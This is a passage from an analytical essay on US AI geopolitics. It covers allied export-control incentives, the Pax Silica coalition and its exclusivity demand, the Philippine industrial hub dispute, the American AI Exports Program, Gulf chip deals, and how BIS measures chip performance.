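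The third premise is the weakest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found that construction speed mattered more than electricity prices or taxes. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, and move the United States from first to fifth in their ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. American companies therefore gain from partners that can build quickly, and the partners gain tax revenue and some influence over how companies use AI.

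This is a good reason to build data centers together, but it does not show that the Netherlands gains from giving up sales to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also note that a country with even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could do real damage by taking it offline, much as oil exporters can by cutting supply. Partners may welcome having that power, though Washington may not want them to have it.

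### An ally's choice, in numbers

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what the third premise requires. An ally's company earns 6 a year from selling machines to China. When American companies have to leave the market, it can earn 4 more by taking their customers, or 2 more if a company from a second ally also competes for them. The ally's government worries about Chinese weapons and values an effective export control at 4, but the control is effective only if both allies follow it.

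| The ally's choice | Second ally follows | Second ally backfills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the control | 4 | 0 |
| Backfill | 10 | 8 |
| Follow, and receive a benefit worth 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Backfill, and expect a penalty of 7 | 3 | 1 |

Without a benefit or threat from Washington, each ally does better to backfill whatever the other does. Washington can change that with a benefit worth 7, such as finance or guaranteed chips, or with an expected penalty of 7, such as a tariff costing 14 that the ally thinks has an even chance of coming. Either works only if the ally trusts the other to follow. If the other backfills, the ally still does better to backfill, by 8 to 7 with the benefit and by 1 to 0 with the penalty. Binding duties help because they give each ally a reason to trust the other.

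The ally earned 6 before the American controls. Under the threat, it follows the control and ends up with 4, so joining makes it worse off and it has a reason to find machines and parts that Washington cannot control. With the benefit, it ends up with 11. Only the benefit makes the third premise true, and the United States has to pay for it.

Actual policy has mixed the two. The Dutch and Japanese governments restricted some of their chip-making exports in 2023 after American pressure. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chip-making machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

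### Objections from allies

Many allied governments doubt that they can rely on the United States. In reactions to the Action Plan published by CNAS (2025), Vivek Chilukuri saw a tension between calling publicly for "dominance" and wanting allies to build on American technology. He expected foreign governments to worry that Washington would use AI as economic leverage, as it had used trade. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* reports a fear in Europe and elsewhere that the United States could use a "kill switch" on their AI systems during a diplomatic dispute. It proposes combining American technology with an allied stack, because allies are strong in some areas where America is weak, such as chip manufacturing. It also found that governments favoring local companies over American ones in their purchasing was "more a risk than a reality" in early 2026, so the worry had not yet cost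 American companies much.

The US tone at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 adds to the doubt about what kind of alliance is meant. Vice President JD Vance mentioned "America" 20 times and "collaboration" once, according to *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (Knight, 2025), and the American delegation refused to sign the joint statement. Christina Knight, a former adviser at the US AI Safety Institute, agrees with Vance that America should lead, but argues that it cannot do so without allies to help shape standards and regulation.

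Allies can also threaten the United States. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* advises countries that want to build a frontier model together to expect American tariffs and a cutoff of Nvidia chips, and to threaten in return to slow or divert supplies such as ASML's machines. Such a threat would be risky for the Netherlands, because ASML depends on American parts and customers. But TSMC needs ASML's machines to make Nvidia's chips, so an American penalty that provoked a Dutch cutoff would soon hurt Nvidia too.

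## Pax Silica and the demand to choose a side

The Action Plan proposed an alliance but did not name its members. The State Department began signing them up on 12 December 2025, when seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs the initiative and has been recruiting signatories since. He explained why on a visit to the Philippines in May 2026, referring to China. When 90 percent of a critical input comes from one country, he said, "you don't have a supply chain, you have a hostage chain", according to The Straits Times' *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub*.

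### What the signatories promised

The Declaration is about two pages long, and its full text is in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). In it, the governments encourage cooperation on eight layers of technology, listed here from the bottom up: energy, minerals processing, transport, advanced manufacturing, chips and compute, communication networks, frontier models, and software applications. The list extends further down than the AI stack in American export policy, to the metals and electricity that chip factories and data centers need, but it leaves out technical standards.

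The signatories also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", screen investments more carefully, and help each other enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. Without naming China, they object to "overcapacity" and "dumping", the usual complaints about subsidized Chinese exports. They "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole stack.

That promise to endeavor is the firmest commitment in the text. Elsewhere the governments affirm, recognize, believe, encourage and intend. The words "non-binding" do not appear, but the text contains no "shall" obligations and provides for no budget, secretariat, vote or penalty. This makes Pax Silica a coalition rather than a treaty alliance. The text also does not stop a signatory from joining a rival group, which became important eight months later.

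### From seven signatories to 26

| Date | New signatories |
| --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates |
| February 2026 | India |
| March 2026 | Sweden |
| April 2026 | Finland, Philippines |
| May 2026 | Norway |
| June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal |
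| July 2026 | Italy |

India's absence from the first list drew criticism at home. India signed on the last day of its AI summit in February, sooner than expected, according to Bhandari (2026), who writes for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Qatar and the UAE bring cheap energy and large state investment funds, but neither is a democracy, so Pax Silica is a looser grouping than the "entente" of democracies that Amodei proposed.

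The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the whole EU. It expected stronger supply chains and new business for European companies, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Critics in Europe worried that the EU would lose some freedom to set its own export controls. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy, Sweden and Finland have also signed individually, but France, Spain and Poland have not.

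After the United States, the most important governments for a coalition on chip supply chains are those of Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, but they are not signatories. Taiwan took part in the first summit but did not sign, perhaps because most signatories do not recognize it as a state. The Netherlands joined within days of the launch as a non-signing partner, and some Dutch officials and companies feared further limits on ASML's sales to China. Canada and Estonia are observers.

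### The Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement

In June 2026 the State Department published a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. By August the Declaration had 25 signatories and the Statement had 35, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

The Declaration is about supply chains, while the Statement is mostly about domestic policy. Its signatories commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Helberg said the future of AI would depend on who builds capacity fastest, not on who regulates first, according to Mussa's report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, *Эстония присоединилась к возглавляемой США инициативе Pax Silica* (2026).

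Both of those reports call the Statement a Pax Silica declaration, which is a common confusion. Lithuania's case shows that the Statement and the Pax Silica Declaration are separate. LRT's *Lietuva prisijungė prie JAV iniciatyvos stiprinti bendradarbiavimą DI srityje* (2026) reports that Lithuania signed the Statement in June. In September its foreign minister said it still only planned to join the Declaration, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

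Early membership figures are unreliable too. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatory states at the launch, but the initiative did not reach that number until Sweden signed in March. Any count of 35 members includes at least ten that have promised only to favor growth in their AI policy.

### The August letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the Statement. The draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and described signing the Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

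A leaked draft letter warned that Washington would exclude countries from its coalition if they also joined China's framework, according to TechCentral's *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world’s AI alliances* (2026). That framework was WAICO, the AI cooperation organization China had launched a month earlier. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes that the draft never names China. Countries that chose the American side would get access to members-only AI investment opportunities, according to Stanciuc's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026).

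In the letter, the State Department wrote about the duties of Declaration signatories, but the 35 addressees included Estonia and Lithuania, which had not signed it. The Declaration also contains no duty of exclusivity. Its signatories had agreed only to cooperate, so the State Department was reading that duty into the text.

It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter, but by October it was making the demand in public. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a department statement that countries cannot be trusted partners "while substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision". This is slightly softer than the draft, because "substantively" could exempt a country that signs a Chinese text and then does very little. The State Department would decide how much engagement is too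 much.

The argument for exclusivity is about trust. An American official told Reuters that it was hard to see how a country could credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative to promote a competing one. That worry is reasonable if partners are going to share plans for chip factories and ports, but the demand is still stricter than NATO's treatment of Turkey. It is also hard to reconcile with Washington's own approval of sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

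I think the larger problem is which countries the threat affects. 

Japan would be unlikely to join WAICO even without the threat. The threat matters only for countries that want something from both powers, and some of those might choose China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls countries that want something from both powers "swing countries". He told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court them because it is building a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies.

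### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan is the test case for the demand to choose a side. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai, where Kazakhstan became one of WAICO's 29 founding members, alongside Russia and Pakistan.

Kazakhstan can offer both sides minerals that AI hardware requires and cheap electricity for data centers. Its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, according to Kazakh officials. The two figures are hard to compare, because the first is the maximum for a project that will take years and the second is one year of investment. Leaving WAICO would not automatically end Chinese investment in Kazakhstan, although Beijing could retaliate.

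Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat now affiliated with Harvard, described her country's position as "very precarious" and said, "We don't want this binary choice." In late October, ten weeks after the draft letter leaked, the Associated Press still described Kazakhstan as a member of both groups. If Washington expels Kazakhstan, the coalition will lose a supplier of the minerals it exists to secure, but if Washington does nothing, other governments will conclude that they can ignore the demand.

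Some published membership lists put Singapore in both WAICO and Pax Silica, but both Next Web articles from August name Kazakhstan as the only country in both. The August count is more plausible because Singapore is a founder of Pax Silica, and the State Department signed a further declaration with it in November, a month after declaring dual membership unacceptable.

### The San Francisco Declaration

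That further text, the San Francisco Declaration, dates from 15 November 2026. Ten governments signed it at a "Founders Retreat" that Helberg convened: the seven founders of Pax Silica and the next three countries to join, Qatar, the UAE and India. No EU country signed, nor did Kazakhstan or the Philippines.

The signatories agreed on two definitions, which Tulsa Today printed in full:

- Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and the means of producing them. They qualify if "hostile actors" could use them to gain a military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if their misuse could threaten the participants' security.
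- Critical infrastructure is the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains run on, such as ports, communication networks, energy supplies and logistics software. It qualifies if disruption, hostile control or leaked data would cause significant harm.

An extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML would clearly count as a sensitive technology, and a container port that ships chips would count as critical infrastructure. Open-weight models are harder to classify, because software is on the list but nobody can steal a model that its developer gives away. The signatories did not define "hostile actors", and India, Israel and Qatar would probably name different ones. An export control, by contrast, specifies the items and destinations it covers.

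The governments also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department's announcement proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The Declaration has no deadlines, penalties or inspections, and no ban on joining other groups. As a compromise on vocabulary, it uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

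Signing did not guarantee access to American chips. The BIS licence rule of the same day covers two of the signatories, Singapore and the UAE.

### The money

In March 2026, Helberg announced that the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium for Pax Silica whose members together manage up to $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). He named SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi as participants. The investors have not promised the $1 trillion to Pax Silica.

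The $250 million was also not guaranteed. The State Department said that it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the money from foreign assistance, according to a statement quoted in Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*. Congress has to appropriate such money, and the department then has to commit it to a recipient and pay it out. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), by the small outlet Bureaucracy Times, searched the public records and could not establish that any of these steps had happened.

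A second project is the "Silicon Highway", a system for checking cargo with AI that would start in Panama. The State Department invited applications on 12 August for awards of up to $50 million and stopped accepting them eight days later. The public listing gives the program's estimated total funding as $0. The discrepancy may be a clerical error, but Bureaucracy Times had found no award by 17 November. Senate appropriators have asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica.

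Pax Silica may not need much American public money if private investors follow. The Philippines is where that idea faces its first real test.

### The Philippine hub

The first industrial hub under Pax Silica is to occupy 4,000 acres (about 1,620 hectares) of New Clark City, a government development on former American military land about 100 kilometers north of Manila. It would produce inputs for American supply chains, including semiconductors and critical minerals. *Trump’s Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* (Le, 2026) reports that the Philippine government expects up to $70 billion in investment and 200,000 jobs. *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub* (Seth, 2026) reports that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. promised "quality jobs" in his July address to the nation.

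The economic argument for the hub is that the Philippines has some of the world's largest nickel reserves but exports much of its ore raw. Ceferino Rodolfo, a trade undersecretary, wants to process nickel and copper into metals for batteries, chips and data centers, which would keep more of the value in the country. Daily Tribune's *Investors’ Lease Act, BCDA Law to govern Pax Silica’s AI hub* (2026) reports that about 20 firms had expressed interest by May. That does not commit them to invest, and Helberg did not name the companies that came with him. However, the head of the agency that owns the land said that New Clark City would not allow heavy industry, so large-scale smelting would presumably have to happen elsewhere.

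That agency is the Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), which turns former bases into commercial land. Its president, Joshua Bingcang, had to answer a Wall Street Journal report from April that the hub would be under American jurisdiction. The Indian Express' *Why the Pax Silica-backed Luzon AI hub sparked a sovereignty debate* summarizes the report, and Bingcang's replies contradict it on nearly every point:

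| Issue | Wall Street Journal report | Philippine officials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law on the site | US common law | Philippine law |
| Immunity | Protection like an embassy's | None |
| Control | US administration | BCDA approves the plans |
| Lease | Two years, renewable for 99 | Two years rent-free, later terms open |

Bingcang lent support to the report in May when he said of diplomatic immunity, "That's their request, but we did not agree to that." Helberg told reporters that investors needed "durability and certainty" through changes of government, according to Daily Tribune's *US proposes legal protections, diplomatic immunity for AI hub investors* (2026). Asked whether Washington would keep pushing for immunity, he declined to get ahead of the negotiations. A week later he denied that the United States had sought it, contradicting Bingcang.

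Even the Philippine account varies between reports. All cite the law that created the BCDA, but some add the Investors' Lease Act, which lets foreigners lease land long-term, and others add the Special Economic Zone Act, which covers investment incentives. Both acts could apply. The dispute matters to investors because the choice of law decides which courts would hear a claim if a later government changed the terms.

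Opponents object to the hub's environmental and economic effects as well as its legal status. The Center for Environmental Concerns' *Pax Silica and the Cost of “Progress”* (2026) argues that the damage would extend far beyond the site, to mines, power plants and farmland. Chip factories need ultrapure water and produce contaminated wastewater. The group wants a nationwide assessment of the whole supply chain and fears that foreign companies will take most of the profit while the Philippines supplies land and ore. Rodolfo replied that the country exports raw minerals anyway, and that environmental and labor laws would apply to the hub.

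The area's Indigenous Aeta communities fear losing their homes. About 40 households, or roughly 200 people, might have to move, according to IBTimes UK's *'They Used a Child to Welcome That Orange Guy'* (2026). Bingcang said the project would displace no Indigenous community and that the site was public land that a 1992 law had set aside for industry. Either claim is difficult to check because the BCDA had still not settled the site's boundaries in early November, according to EconoTimes' *Manila Protesters Challenge U.S.-Led Pax Silica Plan Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026).

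Thousands of people joined growing protests in the week before Trump arrived in Manila for a mid-November summit of Southeast Asian leaders, some chanting "No to Pax Silica". Human Rights Watch counted 245 arrests on 15 November, and lawyers said 19 of those arrested were children. *Why Donald Trump's AI Pax Silica Project Prompted Protests in Philippines* (Giella, 2026) cites reports of more than 300 arrests. The marchers also opposed the war in Iran and Trump's visit, so the turnout does not measure opposition to the hub alone. Foreign activists condemned the arrests, according to *'The whole world is watching'* (Interaksyon, 2026).

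Helberg expected construction to begin in 2027, according to BusinessWorld's *BCDA rejects US jurisdiction claims on AI hub* (2026), while Bingcang aimed to break ground before the end of 2028. The two governments have until about spring 2028 to agree on terms, and Filipinos will elect Marcos's successor that May.

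## Exporting the American AI stack

Pax Silica mostly covers the inputs to American AI, such as metals, factories and ports. The Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program is a separate scheme to sell the finished product. It has officially been called the American SI Exports Program since Trump renamed the technology.

Trump created the program with Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. According to the White House's text of the order, the program aims to extend American leadership and "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up, but in late October the International Trade Administration (2025), the Commerce agency in charge, was still asking the public how the program should work. The agency accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

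### What a package must contain

The idea is that a foreign ministry or company can get everything it needs for AI from one group of suppliers. A "full-stack" package therefore has five layers. The rules on who may supply each are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026):

| Layer | Examples | Who may supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
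| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | At least 51 percent American content by value |
| Data | Systems for preparing and labeling data | Nobody from a "country of concern" |
| Models | AI models and systems | Companies with majority American ownership, with an exception for some open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for models and data | Nobody from a country of concern |
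| Applications | Software for schools, farms, hospitals or armies | Nobody from a country of concern |

An American company may build a package around a French open-weight model if it does the installation and support itself, but not around a Chinese one, because China falls in the legal category "country of concern". This rules out the strongest open-weight models now available.

The hardware rule counts value from manufacturing in the United States, so a chip made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan may have little American content even if Nvidia designed it. Suppose a package's hardware costs $100 million, with $70 million for chips that have 20 percent American content and $30 million for servers and cooling that have 90 percent. The American content is $14 million plus $27 million, or $41 million, which is below the threshold. Commerce can still approve the package, because meeting the threshold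 only creates a presumption in its favor.

Each consortium of companies needs an "anchor member", an American company with experience of selling abroad, but does not need a buyer. Energy supply is optional in the proposal, although *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, by the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, counts it as part of the stack.

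### How Commerce chooses, and who pays

The Commerce Secretary decides whether a package serves the national interest, after consulting the State, War and Energy departments and the White House science office. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of packages. Officials prefer markets where a buyer is choosing between American and Chinese technology and Washington could change the decision, but any market can qualify.

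In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) objected that the government had named no target markets and set only vague criteria. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, warned that giving the government so much discretion leaves room for cronyism.

Chosen packages go on a "menu" that American commercial diplomats show to foreign buyers. The companies behind them get faster handling of licence applications, introductions to foreign officials, and referrals to three agencies that can provide financial support. The Export-Import Bank makes and guarantees loans, the International Development Finance Corporation buys shares in projects and insures investors against political risk, and the Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies. The State Department coordinates the three agencies.

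None of this help is certain. Each agency keeps its own lending standards, and BIS can still refuse the licence. The order also provided no dedicated funding. IFP, a Washington think tank, supports the program but describes its funds as "nowhere near enough to support industry expansion everywhere".

### What the buyer accepts

The security requirements in the call for proposals apply to the sellers, who must describe how they will protect the software and data. The buyer's obligations come later, in an export licence or an agreement between governments. Qatar's agreement of November 2026 requires data centers to control physical and remote access and carry out "Know Your Customer" checks, and BIS will monitor them, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

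Physical controls make it harder to smuggle chips out of the data center, and remote-access controls limit who can use them from abroad. Customer checks require the operator to find out who is renting the chips and who owns each customer.

### What Washington added in India

At India's AI summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios announced several additions to the program, which the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists. The National Champions Initiative would bring a partner country's leading AI companies into the American package for that country. The April call for proposals made this an exception that Commerce grants case by case. (American officials may also name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic "AI national champions", according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, but that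 is a separate plan.)

The U.S. Tech Prosperity Corps, which Brookings calls the U.S. Tech Corps, is a new branch of the Peace Corps. Its volunteers would help partner countries install AI applications in public services. If Ding is right that technologies spread through people who can apply them, the Corps could be one of the more useful additions, though that depends on how many volunteers go.

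The Treasury also promised a World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI. The Export-Import Bank, the Development Finance Corporation, the State Department and the Small Business Administration announced new financing programs. The White House announcement gave no amounts for any of them.

### Thirty-three packages and no sales figure

Companies submitted 78 applications by the June deadline. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times as many as expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But former Commerce officials told Politico it was far fewer than expected, according to GPPi. Officials also complained to IANS that there were too few staff for the work.

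On 16 November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, and several lead more than one, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The chosen consortia receive government support but no export contract.

Salesforce's package shows why the number of packages is a poor measure of new exports. It runs on the company's own cloud, so a foreign customer would rent the hardware layer and might never import a chip. Salesforce told Stan's readers about government work it already supports in more than 30 countries, but mentioned no new buyer.

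Critics had predicted that the program would help companies with deals they would have made anyway. Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* calls the pull toward easy markets "commercial gravity". CNAS (2025) advised the government to spend its limited money on "swing markets", countries that matter more to Washington than to private investors. It also recommended more flexible packages, and Commerce has since moved that way. A second round, due to open on 30 November, is for consortia with a particular deal in view, which need to supply only the layers that deal requires.

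The largest official figure covers all industries, not only AI. In October, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) reported $383 billion in contracts that American companies had won with government help since January 2025. Some of those companies would have won without the help.

### A campus in Abu Dhabi

Most of the chips Washington has promised abroad come under agreements with Gulf governments rather than through the menu. The biggest project is in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus outside Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati technology company G42 leads the consortium behind the campus. The first part is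 Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data center for OpenAI. At full size the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

Washington has approved far fewer chips than the planned campus would need. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, G42's 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the campus's planned capacity. American companies can get their own licences, so the final number should be higher. Since November 2026, chips for the UAE have needed a licence unless every party to the deal has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight.

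In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target in a video. The Stargate site is next to an air base that American aircraft use. By September, the UAE was planning to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report based on six unnamed people. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

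An executive at a state AI company said, however, that construction had "never stopped", and the first 200 megawatts were almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. The executive has a reason to sound confident, but both reports can be true if the UAE is finishing the first buildings while redesigning the rest.

Qatar's agreement came on 23 November, the day Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Commerce agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, 100,000 of them for the Qatari state company QAI and 200,000 for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. Biden's Diffusion Rule would have capped a country like Qatar at about 50,000, with some exceptions. The comparison is rough because Commerce did not specify the type of chip.

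| | Announced | Approved | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE campus | 5 gigawatts | G42: the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips | First 200 megawatts almost finished |
| Qatar | Chips worth "tens of billions of dollars" | Commerce has agreed to authorize up to 300,000 | Agreement less than two weeks old |
| Export program | 33 packages | No licence comes with selection | Packages on offer |

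The United States has promised less in its agreements with richer allies. The Technology Prosperity Deals it signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea in autumn 2025 are memoranda on joint research, standards and investment, and they allocate no chips.

### "If we do not sell, China will"

The usual argument for exporting AI, whether through the menu or through Gulf deals, has three premises:

1. If American companies do not supply a country, Chinese companies will.
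2. A country that builds on one supplier's technology finds it costly to leave.
3. The supplier's government gains influence over that country.

The precedent usually cited is Huawei's success in selling telecom networks. In 2020 the first Trump administration responded with the Clean Network, a campaign to persuade other countries to use "trusted" suppliers. GPPi judges the results "mixed".

The first premise was true of telecoms. Huawei sold good equipment cheaply, often with loans from Chinese state banks. No large American company made competing radio equipment, so Washington could only recommend European and South Korean suppliers. AI chips are different because Huawei cannot make enough of them. If Washington refused to let a Gulf state buy American chips today, that state would mostly have to make do with fewer, since China has few to spare. This will change if Chinese production grows,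 and Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* for winning markets now, "while China is still ramping up production". But anyone can already download Chinese models such as Kimi K3, whether or not an American company offers an alternative.

Huawei's customers found it costly to leave. Early 5G networks ran on top of 4G ones, and the two worked together reliably only if they came from the same supplier. An operator with Huawei's 4G antennas that wanted Nokia for 5G therefore had to replace the old antennas too. When Britain ordered operators in 2020 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, it expected its restrictions to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Britain went ahead anyway, so the cost discouraged leaving but did not prevent it.

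A data center creates a similar tie through its buildings, power contracts and software written for Nvidia's chips. A model creates a much weaker one, because a developer can often switch by sending the same requests to another company's model and testing the results. The tie is weakest with a downloaded open-weight model, since the company that released it cannot take the copy back. If buyers can easily drop Chinese models, they can drop American ones too, and only the chips and cloud services in the American package would make it hard to leave.

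The hardest premise to establish is that supplying technology brings influence. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied it. If the report was right, supplying the equipment gave Beijing intelligence, but not necessarily control over African governments. In Britain, Huawei's large share of the networks did not stop the government from removing the company. British policy changed because an American rule of May 2020 cut Huawei off from chips, which made British security officials doubt its future equipment.

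The UAE kept Huawei in its phone networks even though American objections helped to stall a $23 billion arms purchase that included F-35 fighters. Yet the Emirati AI company G42 gave up Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips, which had no close rival. This supports attaching conditions to sales of scarce chips, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed using as leverage with "geopolitical swing states". The same reasoning applies poorly to subsidies for chatbots and office software, because buyers can get those from many suppliers.

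### Objections and the administration's replies

Each data center abroad gives Chinese companies another possible way to use American chips. The administration responded with the November 2026 rule on remote access. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the administration said it would promote American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" while protecting national security. In the rule itself, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Commerce threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to know whether it works. It gives buyers a new reason to hesitate, since a government could lose access because of what one of its companies did.

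Another objection is that chips sold abroad are chips that American companies cannot buy. In 2025 some senators tried to give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips bound for China and other countries of concern. The measure would not have covered the Gulf, and Congress dropped it in December. Nvidia said it does not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. The objection applies less to Qatar's agreement, because two thirds of the chips would go to American operators. The rest of the objection depends on whether the United States is short of chips or of data centers and power. If a chip would wait a year in Virginia for a building and a power connection, the United States loses little by sending it to Doha.

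Customers may also resent the dependence on American technology that the argument for exports relies on. GPPi contrasts Pax Silica, which "speaks the language of partnership", with an export program whose message is "buy American". GPPi also expects Washington to use the packages as a bargaining chip, for example by offering restricted chips only to countries that buy the other layers too. However, the European companies Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens showed some enthusiasm when the Commerce Department asked for comments, because a place in a consortium could help them sell abroad.

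Kratsios replied in India that the program helps "independent partners" build on American technology while keeping sensitive data within their borders. The program still restricts when a foreign company can supply the main model in a package. Under the national champions rule, the French company Mistral could do so in a package for France if Commerce granted an exception. In a package for Kenya, it could do so only if its models were open-weight and an American company deployed and supported them.

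## Denying China chips and computing power

The Commerce Department, which approves chip sales to the Gulf, also enforces the rules that keep the best chips out of China. In October 2022 those rules covered AI chips and the machines that make them. They now also cover the memory that AI chips need and the computing time that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### How BIS measures a chip

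BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

The speed is the chip's theoretical peak. Multiplying it by the number of bits makes chips that work at different precisions comparable, because a chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies above 12 million "aggregate TPP", the total for all the chips involved. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) rounds this to about 750 H100s or H200s. The H200 has the same TPP because it is an H100 with more and faster memory.

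Reaching the threshold takes fewer of the newer chips. Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Nvidia's B300 at 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 54,000, so about 220 B300s would reach it.

| Chip | TPP | Position for a buyer in China, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | About 8,000 | Chinese product |
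| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Nvidia B300 | About 54,000 | Presumption of denial |

TPP does not measure a chip's memory or software, which can matter as much as its speed. BIS therefore adds other limits, such as a cap on memory speed for the chips it will consider licensing to China.

Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination and the buyer. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to anyone in about 45 countries, up from about 40, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also need one to supply a company anywhere in the world if its headquarters or parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that the second requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Tolomia,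 *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, 2026).

### From the first controls to the H200

BIS justified the October 2022 controls by citing China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and its human rights abuses. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

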